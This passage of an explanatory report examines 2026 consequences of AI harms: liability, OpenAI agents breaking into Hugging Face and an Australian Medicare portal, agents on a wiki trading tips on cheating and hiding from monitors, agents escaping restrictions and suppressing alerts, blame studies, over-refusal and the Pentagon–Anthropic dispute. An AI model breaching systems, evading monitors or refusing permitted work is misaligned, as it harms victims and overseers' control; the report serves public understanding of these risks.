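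Some laws set a deadline for removing harmful material. The American Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid report that the person shown did not consent. This is far quicker than a lawsuit, but it doesn't change the system that made the image.

### Why companies may still skip the precaution

Many harms are too small to sue over. Moffatt used an online tribunal with low fees, but most people would not have spent 15 months on the claim. Suppose a chatbot's mistake costs each of 10,000 customers $60, a total of $600,000. If 50 of them sue and win, the company pays $3,000, or 0.5% of the harm. A class action, in which one lawsuit covers everyone affected, can solve this problem, but many companies' terms of use require customers to bring disputes individually.

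Some victims with large losses don't sue either. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe thinks this was rational for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry.

Other defendants cannot pay in full. A company with only $10 million cannot lose more than that, however much harm it does. In the original example, testing would cut its expected loss from $1 million to $0.2 million, so it would not spend $2 million on testing even if victims won every case.

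Character.AI, for example, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Kentucky and Pennsylvania had sued it earlier that year, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bankruptcy normally halts private lawsuits, and anyone owed money has to share what is left with the other creditors. The families who settled had an advantage because Google, which can easily afford to pay, was also a defendant.

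*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reports that the bankruptcy court approved a procedure for selling Character.AI on 4 November. The company says it will close its platform if nobody makes an offer that would keep it running, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Closure would stop its chatbots from harming anyone, but it would also take the platform away from more than 20 million monthly users, most of whom presumably have no complaint about it. Lawsuits were only one of several causes of the bankruptcy, so the case is weak evidence of what liability alone can do.

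Insurance can make victims more likely to be paid, but it can also give the company less reason to be careful. If the premium is the same whether or not the company does its $2 million of testing, the testing saves it nothing. An insurer can restore the incentive by offering a discount of more than $2 million to companies that do the testing, but it needs enough data to know how much the testing reduces the risk.

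Some insurers have decided not to cover harm from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some of its other policies. A rich company without cover has a stronger reason to be careful because it would pay any damages itself, but the victims of a small company without cover may get nothing. Other insurers have begun to sell separate policies for AI failures.

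Finally, many breaches of norms are legal. Rob Pike could hardly have sued over an unwanted thank-you letter, and someone whose friend refuses to apologise because a chatbot took the friend's side can't sue either. A landlord who gets a rude letter from a tenant's assistant has no claim unless the letter is defamatory, threatening or otherwise unlawful. Making all of this illegal would be a bad idea, because people would have to worry about lawsuits whenever they were rude.

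Liability can still reinforce some informal norms. Judges in negligence cases often look at what careful companies do. If most developers start testing their models for flattery or adding parental controls, a company that does neither will find it harder to claim it took reasonable care. Calo says norms about reasonable AI safety are still emerging, so judges have little to compare a company with.

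### Criminal penalties for companies and for AI

Slabe wants companies to face criminal charges as well as claims for damages. Under his proposal, a company would commit an offence if an AI system it developed and deployed caused harm above a certain threshold, unless the company could prove it had taken reasonable precautions. He bases this on a British law that makes large organisations responsible for failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would not need to show what the AI intended, and could act even if the victim preferred not to sue. A court could order a company to withdraw a model or improve its safety programme under supervision.

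The company would have to prove that it was careful, which makes sense because it has most of the evidence. Slabe admits that offences like this rarely produce convictions, but thinks they could still change how companies behave. That depends on companies taking the threat of prosecution seriously, and they may stop doing so if prosecutors never bring a case. The threshold would also exclude small harms, which are the ones least likely to lead to a lawsuit.

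A few scholars would punish the AI system itself. Gabriel Hallevy argues that if an AI system meets every requirement of an offence, nothing should prevent a court from convicting it, just as courts convict companies. Ying Hu would limit this to robots that make moral decisions, can communicate them and act without immediate supervision. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) begins with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program had $100 a week to spend in an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police took it into custody. Abbott and Sarch think punishment could make sense when an AI system does something criminal and no identifiable person is to blame. Deactivating or reprogramming the system might deter others and publicly condemn the harm. But they conclude against it because it could hurt innocent people, confuse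 the idea of guilt and lead to demands that AI systems have legal rights too. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people, and perhaps wider civil liability. Kolt doubts that AI agents would mind being punished, which is another objection.

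## What consequences followed the break-ins by AI agents in 2026?

AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems several times in 2026. OpenAI, whose agents caused the best-documented cases, stopped tests, paused training twice, moved staff to security and began disclosing more to victims and the public. Attorneys general and the Australian parliament demanded answers, and California sued OpenAI in November. No court had ruled against OpenAI by then, and the company chose most of these consequences itself.

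The agents were being tested or trained, and no human told them to enter these systems. Indirect sanctions should work unusually well in such cases. OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and could switch them off, so nobody had to search for an anonymous operator, as Scott Shambaugh had to. The main difficulty was noticing what the agents had done.

### How long each step took

In June one of OpenAI's agents got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. In July OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The table gives times in days from each break-in.

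| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI noticed | 19 July (day 8) | By 12 August (day 55) |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July (day 10) | 10 September (day 84) |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July (day 10) | 24 September (day 98) |
| First change | 19 July: OpenAI began stopping the tests (day 8) | 15 September: the portal went offline (day 89) |

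The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Medicare dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on government emails. The 84-day figure for the delay uses both American and Australian dates. The agent got in early on 19 June Australian time, which makes the delay 83 days.

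OpenAI found the Medicare break-in up to 55 days after it happened, while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and took at least another 29 days to report it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it.

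The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not see the message until the following afternoon. They took four more days to confirm the weakness and take the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. Taking the portal offline protected Medicare but did not affect the agent. Any change in how OpenAI's agents behaved came from steps the company had been taking since July because of Hugging Face.

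Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion itself and responded to it, largely with AI of its own. Dubach, a blogger who summarises the company's later report, says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's security alert.

OpenAI responded more slowly than a count from 11 July suggests. One of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, about seven weeks before the company stopped the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), California's lawsuit alleges that a monitoring tool flagged agents searching for weaknesses on 27 June and that OpenAI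 took this for part of the test.

OpenAI tried to fix the problem before the attack. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, its security team removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the internal service that the agents had been misusing. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, the day the repair was completed, according to OpenAI's timeline. The people in charge of the repair did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. This knowledge isn't lost when one person rebukes another, because the person who objects is the one who noticed the breach.

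On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three other organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest breach may therefore have stayed secret for about as long as the one at Medicare. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. He said it would report any such case within days of finding it.

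### What OpenAI changed

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, which it had never meant to release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company said the work had caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI moved staff to security and safety but did not say how many. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* relays a Reuters report in which one source put the number at about a quarter of the engineers who run the company's production systems. Five people told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns for years, including with the company's executives and board. If so, OpenAI knew of the concerns long before it moved these staff.

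OpenAI also extended its monitoring. It already used software to read the reasoning that models write before they act and to alert staff to signs of misconduct, but this software did not cover the tests that led to the attack. The company now requires it whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

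OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI produced both results itself after the breach, when it knew what to look for. If they are roughly right, it could have prevented much of the harm with safeguards it already gave its customers.

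OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, using around 7,000 specialised chips. By 26 September it had notified over 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

### Pressure from outside

Hugging Face was in the strongest position to press for consequences, but it did not. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

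In August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records of the incident. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts the number of states at 15. They objected that OpenAI had tested the agents without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. Such a letter does a company little harm by itself, but it makes a later lawsuit easier.

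California went further and sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, first issued a subpoena on 30 September. Infobae reports his claim that OpenAI replied with a 14-page letter about facts it had already published and provided none of the documents he had requested. He filed the suit on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times.

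OpenAI had made only 27 of those 80 cases public, according to the state. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. That objection has some merit, though Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

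The fines could turn out to be tiny. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it has named two parts of OpenAI. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI says it spends more than that every day reviewing its records. But a court could count violations differently. If it fined each of the two defendants $2,500 for each of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took against Hugging Face, the total would be $88 million. California also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more than the fines.

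California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI even though the state has financial reasons to go easy on the industry. Investment in AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The federal government looks less likely to act, since President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

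The Australian government set up a task force, ordered a rapid review of its own systems and began considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. On 6 October Kwon flew to Sydney and apologised to the parliamentary committee, whose chair called the Medicare break-in "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to come. A separate Senate inquiry asked Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear. The government already planned to introduce AI laws in 2027, and the break-in may make them stricter.

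On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at the government agency Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the break-in "without mutual agreement". Victims may have reasons to keep quiet, such as embarrassment about weak security. If they do keep quiet, the public may never learn that there is anything to object to.

### Which changes came before the pressure?

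OpenAI began most of its emergency repairs before anyone outside the company had connected it to the harm, but it became more open mainly after outsiders had found something.

| Change at OpenAI | Date | What the public knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt the service that agents had misused | By 8 July | Nothing about the escapes |
| Began stopping the tests | 19 July | Hugging Face had reported an attack by unknown agents |
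| Paused training and moved staff | After the attack became public | OpenAI was responsible |
| Promised rules on disclosure | 5 September | Researchers had exposed another incident the day before |
| Told Services Australia | 10 September | Nothing about Medicare |
| Stopped a training run | 20 September | Nothing about that run |
| Announced a wider pause | 25 September | Agents had misbehaved on US government websites |

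OpenAI and California disagree about how OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it connected the alert to Hugging Face on the 20th. California's complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company found out only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's version fits better with The Record's report that Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it disclosed the attack on the 16th. That disclosure may still have helped OpenAI recognise its own agents on the 20th.

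OpenAI also had a selfish reason to hurry, because the alert was about its own systems. By then the agents had gained full control of one of its research clusters, and OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day. The Medicare break-in affected only an outsider, and OpenAI took at least 29 days after logging it to send an email. The comparison is imperfect, because the first attack was still going on and the Medicare one had ended months earlier, but it suggests that OpenAI responded much faster to danger to itself than to harm to others.

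The wiki incident is the clearest example of a developer apparently fixing a problem without disclosing it. OpenAI's agents made thousands of edits to DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German website for software developers, and used its pages to swap tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors. In June, the site's moderators began deleting the pages, a direct sanction on the agents. One agent responded by posting a workaround for the others. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The timing suggests that OpenAI dealt with the agents quietly, but does not prove it.

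OpenAI told the public nothing about this until outside researchers published a report on 4 September. The next day it acknowledged its silence and promised rules for disclosing such incidents (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). It issued its first six reports under those rules on 17 September (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). The researchers' report very likely prompted the promise, since OpenAI made it only a day later.

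They may also have led OpenAI to email Services Australia sooner. OpenAI sent the email five days after making that promise, but it might have been about to do so anyway.

### Did the changes hold?

On 20 September, after the first pause, another agent got past OpenAI's restrictions. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web for obscure information, without access to the live internet. When its searches failed, it sent 18 requests for help to a public chatbot. The automatic shutdown did not work, so staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. That was five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had set for its most severe alerts, although it may not have classed this one as severe.

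Asking a chatbot for help was a much smaller breach than hacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI caught it far sooner. But the agent had done what OpenAI's safety plan assumed it could not do. Training already gave this behaviour a low score, so penalising the model for it had not prevented it. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

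One recurrence cannot show that the changes failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents used to escape eight times a month and that the changes prevented 90% of escapes. OpenAI would still expect 1.6 escapes in the two months after July. If escapes happen independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−1.6) ≈ 0.80

Even very successful changes would probably be followed by another escape. If the changes had achieved nothing, OpenAI would expect 16 escapes. Counting all the escapes in those two months would help to tell these cases apart, but the count could be misleadingly low because OpenAI had paused some of its training, which gave agents fewer chances to escape, or misleadingly high because it had improved its monitoring, which made it more likely to notice escapes.

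OpenAI's own tests are better evidence. During the second pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown weaknesses, so the July and August changes had not fully secured the environments. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

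Nobody outside OpenAI has fully checked these repairs. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified this. In early October, OpenAI had also reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

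### A quick response or a self-chosen penalty?

A defender of OpenAI could say that the system worked. Without an order from any regulator, the company stopped the tests on the day of the alert, named itself two days later, delayed its most valuable research and looked for incidents that nobody else had found. OpenAI may have feared lawsuits and new laws. If so, those threats worked before anyone carried them out, as Ofcom's seem to have done with Grok. OpenAI may also have been alarmed by the attack, which it called a "warning shot". Its staff had good reason to worry about agents that could take over the company's own computers.

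But OpenAI also decided its own punishment, choosing which training to pause and when to resume it. The length of the second pause is disputed. OpenAI counts 11 days, apparently from 20 September, when it stopped the affected run, until training resumed on 1 October. California counts five, probably from the wider pause announced on 25 September.

It is also unclear what prompted that wider pause. OpenAI attributes it to the escape on 20 September, but the company announced the pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that lawmakers and experts were already pressing AI companies to slow down. The escape gave OpenAI a reason to pause, and the publicity may have led it to pause more widely.

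In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups, including METR, examine its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI also reportedly delayed its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but did not confirm that the incidents were the reason.

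OpenAI decided for months what victims and the public would hear, so "a penalty of its own choosing" describes its disclosures much better than its repairs. It would be unfair to describe the whole response that way, because the repairs were expensive and began early.

A legal duty to report would take that decision away from the company. Australia is considering one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome it. OpenAI's own new rules allow up to 12 business days to report incidents that need a minor investigation. If that period had started on 12 August, when OpenAI had logged the Medicare break-in, Australians would have heard about it by 28 August, almost four weeks before their prime minister told them.

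## Do the consequences reach those who could have prevented the harm?

Consequences often fall on whoever is easiest to find, not necessarily on whoever could have prevented the harm. An anonymous operator may escape them while the developer, its other customers and even rival developers bear them. Powerful customers can also penalise a developer for keeping a norm, as Anthropic says the US Defense Department did to it in 2026.

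### One harmful act, four parties

Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a shopping site in a few months, starting with $100,000. Suppose the agent posts 300 reviews falsely claiming that a competitor's kettles catch fire, and the competitor loses sales. One company trained the model, a start-up built and sells the agent, the user gave the instruction, and the shopping site published the reviews.

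| Party | What it probably knew | What it could have changed | What a penalty might make it do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its models sometimes cheat to reach a goal | The model's training, and its filters if it hosts the model | Retrain the model, or make it refuse more requests |
| Operator (the start-up) | The agent could post reviews without asking | The agent's instructions and permissions | Make the agent ask before it posts |
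| User | The goal, but not the method | The instruction, and how often they checked | Give narrower instructions, or stop using agents |
| Platform (the shopping site) | Hundreds of similar reviews had arrived | Its checks on reviewers | Accept reviews only from buyers |

Kolt points out that the user's vague instruction doesn't settle which sites the agent may use, how often it should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Penalising the user might encourage clearer instructions, but few people would think to tell an agent not to lie. The start-up and the developer see many more agents at work and are better placed to anticipate that one might.

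If the user had asked for false reviews, most of the blame would shift to the user. The start-up's approval step would not stop the reviews, because the user would approve every one. The developer could still train the model to refuse, but the user might then look for another model that would write them.

If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot see the instruction or correct the user's copy, so only different training before release could have helped. Hu and Rong also stress the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. Someone can reconfigure a harness in hours, and thousands of agents that behave differently can run on the same model. If only one of them posts false reviews, the fault may lie mainly in its harness, which the model's developer may never have seen.

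Several parties can often prevent the same harm, so the best target depends on what the others will do. Suppose 1,000 start-ups sell agents like this one, and each start-up's agents cause $10,000 of harm a year, or $10 million in total. An approval step would cost each start-up $3,000 and prevent 90% of its share. Retraining the model would cost the developer $2 million and prevent 60% of the remaining harm. If every start-up acts, $1 million of harm remains and retraining would prevent only $0.6 million of it, so penalising the start-ups is enough. But if half of them are anonymous and do nothing, $5.5 million remains. Retraining would prevent $3.3 million of that, more than it costs, so it makes sense to put pressure on the developer too.

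### When the nearest person takes the blame

An approval step can also protect the start-up more than it protects the public. A user asked to approve 300 reviews will probably click "yes" without reading most of them, and will then look responsible for all 300. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

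One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the design of the automated cockpit contributed to them. She relies on case studies, which show that blame can be misplaced but not how often this happens.

Experiments on blame give mixed results. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews several in which people typically blamed a human more than an AI for the same action, though they blamed the AI to some extent. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes one in which 513 people read about a decision that put others at risk. When harm followed, participants blamed an AI less than they blamed a human or a corporation. But in another experiment, with 248 people, participants consistently blamed a self-driving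 car more than a human driver for an accident. These studies do not directly test Elish's claim, which concerns a person who supervises a machine, because they compare a person with a machine that does the same thing.

A company can also shift blame on purpose. Ungless and colleagues call it "agency laundering" when someone uses an algorithm to distance themselves from an outcome they are responsible for. They give Air Canada's defence of its chatbot as an example of a failed attempt.

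### One AI's misconduct counts against others

People may lower their opinion of AI systems in general because one of them behaved badly. In Manoli and colleagues' first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. The assistant either installed ordinary software or deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone's work. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to do various immoral things.

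The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story but named the assistant Ezal. Participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. These were the average ratings for the group the assistant belonged to.

| Group | After ordinary conduct | After misconduct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
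| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's misconduct damaged the reputation of both chatbot and human assistants. The misconduct accounted for about 13% of the variation in ratings that other factors did not explain (a partial eta squared of 0.13). The difference between chatbots and humans could be due to chance. In the second experiment, the misconduct affected participants' opinion of AIs but hardly changed their opinion of humans, a clear but fairly small contrast (a partial eta squared of 0.04). Participants also became less inclined to say that AIs deserve moral concern.

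Even after reading about the misconduct, participants thought AIs in general less likely to behave immorally than humans in general, so "double standard" is a slightly misleading name for this result. They already expected some humans to behave badly, so they learned little from one more case. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people have less settled views about AIs than about humans, and see AIs as more alike. The participants were judging a made-up story, and may react differently to a system they use every day.

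Studies of mistakes have found a similar effect. According to a summary by Manoli and colleagues, Longoni and co-authors ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people about errors in government welfare programmes. An algorithm's failure affected people's opinion of other algorithms more than a human's failure affected their opinion of other humans. Longoni and co-authors call this algorithmic transference, and also attribute it to people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans.

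People are sometimes right to distrust one AI agent because of a fault in another. Two agents running on the same weights may well share a fault, so there is more reason to generalise between them than between two people with the same job. But a fault in one company's model is a poor reason to distrust a different company's model.

Shared blame weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose there are ten equally large developers, and one causes a scandal that costs the industry $100 million in lost customers. If the loss is spread evenly, the developer at fault loses $10 million and the other nine lose $90 million. The developer at fault would therefore spend at most $10 million to prevent the scandal, although preventing it is worth $100 million to the industry. The other nine, however, have a reason to press it to be more careful.

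### Do people want to punish the AI itself?

Some people want to punish the AI as well as the company behind it. Ungless and colleagues report that participants in studies by Lima and co-authors held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them. Most were unwilling to give the systems assets or independence, which Lima and co-authors think a system needs before anyone can punish it. The participants also doubted that punishing an AI would deter it or give it what it deserved, and thought punishment could only reform it.

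In practice, people may want to punish a machine even when the punishment means nothing to it. In a 2004 experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, a computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money. They were willing to give up part of their own reward to make the computer get less, although they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it.

Punishing the company may not satisfy people who want the AI system itself punished. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues that victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied by punishing someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap" between what the law does and what the public expects. Mulligan's claim is an argument rather than an experimental result, and Ungless and colleagues say there is very little research on what would satisfy people.

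Whether a punishment satisfies the victim is separate from whether it prevents more harm. Deleting the agent that lied about the kettles might please the competitor, but the start-up could launch an identical copy within minutes. Fining the start-up might leave the competitor just as angry, yet persuade the start-up to change all its agents. If people mainly want the AI reformed, as Lima's participants suggested, retraining it might satisfy them too. But Ungless and colleagues cite evidence that bad feelings can last long after a company withdraws a harmful system.

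### When the fix falls on everyone

A penalty for one harmful answer can lead a company to make its model refuse many harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. A person rebuked for careless medical advice can still help a nurse who asks about doses. A model often has too little information about who is asking to distinguish the nurse from other users, so a broad restriction affects the nurse too.

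Suppose that one in every 1,000 answers to a certain kind of medical question leads to $5,000 of harm, and that each of the other 999 is worth $10 to the person who asked. An answer then does $5 of harm on average and about $10 of good, so the model should keep answering. But the company earns only 5 cents per answer. If it pays for even a fifth of the harm, each answer costs it $1 on average. Refusing costs it only the 5 cents, because people who lose a useful answer cannot sue, so the company would do better to refuse.

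In general, answering does more good than harm if

(1 − q) × V > q × H

where q is the share of answers that cause harm, V is the value of a harmless answer to the user, and H is the size of the harm. A company that cares only about money replaces V with its own profit per answer and H with the damages it expects to pay. It may then refuse useful requests, much as the maker of a useful diagnostic tool might withdraw it if it had to pay for every misdiagnosis. Customers who leave because a model refuses too much push the other way, though most people probably just rephrase the question or give up.

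Restrictions can obstruct even a public health agency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the government and other companies to let the agency use the model. An exception for one agency is better targeted than dropping the restriction for everyone, but a patient or an independent researcher would have much more trouble getting one.

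### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The order comes from a dispute over whether Anthropic may limit what the military does with Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was looser than the ordinary one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

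In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the department move to another supplier.

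On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. Otherwise, he said, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, which would label it a danger to national security, or compel it to comply under a law on goods essential to national security.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

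The department argued that a private company should not constrain the military beyond what the law requires. In a memo, an official claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, warned that it could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war, and complained that the company had become hostile in the press. The official later explained the claim about approving operations, saying the company's leaders had said in a meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Writing for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system.

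Anthropic replied that it could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Nobody presented evidence against this, and the department can test each new model before using it. On 27 August the Californian court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. Judge Rita Lin also found that the designation broke the law it relied on, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She noted that the day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here". The department was still free to choose another supplier.

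A second case, in Washington, concerned a designation under a different law. In April the appeals court there refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges said a refusal by Anthropic had prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military purchasing during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

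On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the law depended on what Anthropic does, not why. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote in dissent that "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law.

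The majority's concern is compatible with the evidence that Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery, because a company can train a model before delivery to refuse certain tasks, and tests might not reveal every such refusal. This is a good reason for the military to be careful about relying on Claude in combat, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for its own accounts. The narrower ban that survived the two rulings covers the department's own systems and contractors' work for the department, and leaves other agencies free to use Claude.

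The original penalty affected many people who had no part in the dispute. The Treasury, the health department and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access to Claude within days, although none of them had been negotiating with Anthropic over weapons or surveillance.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted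 that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

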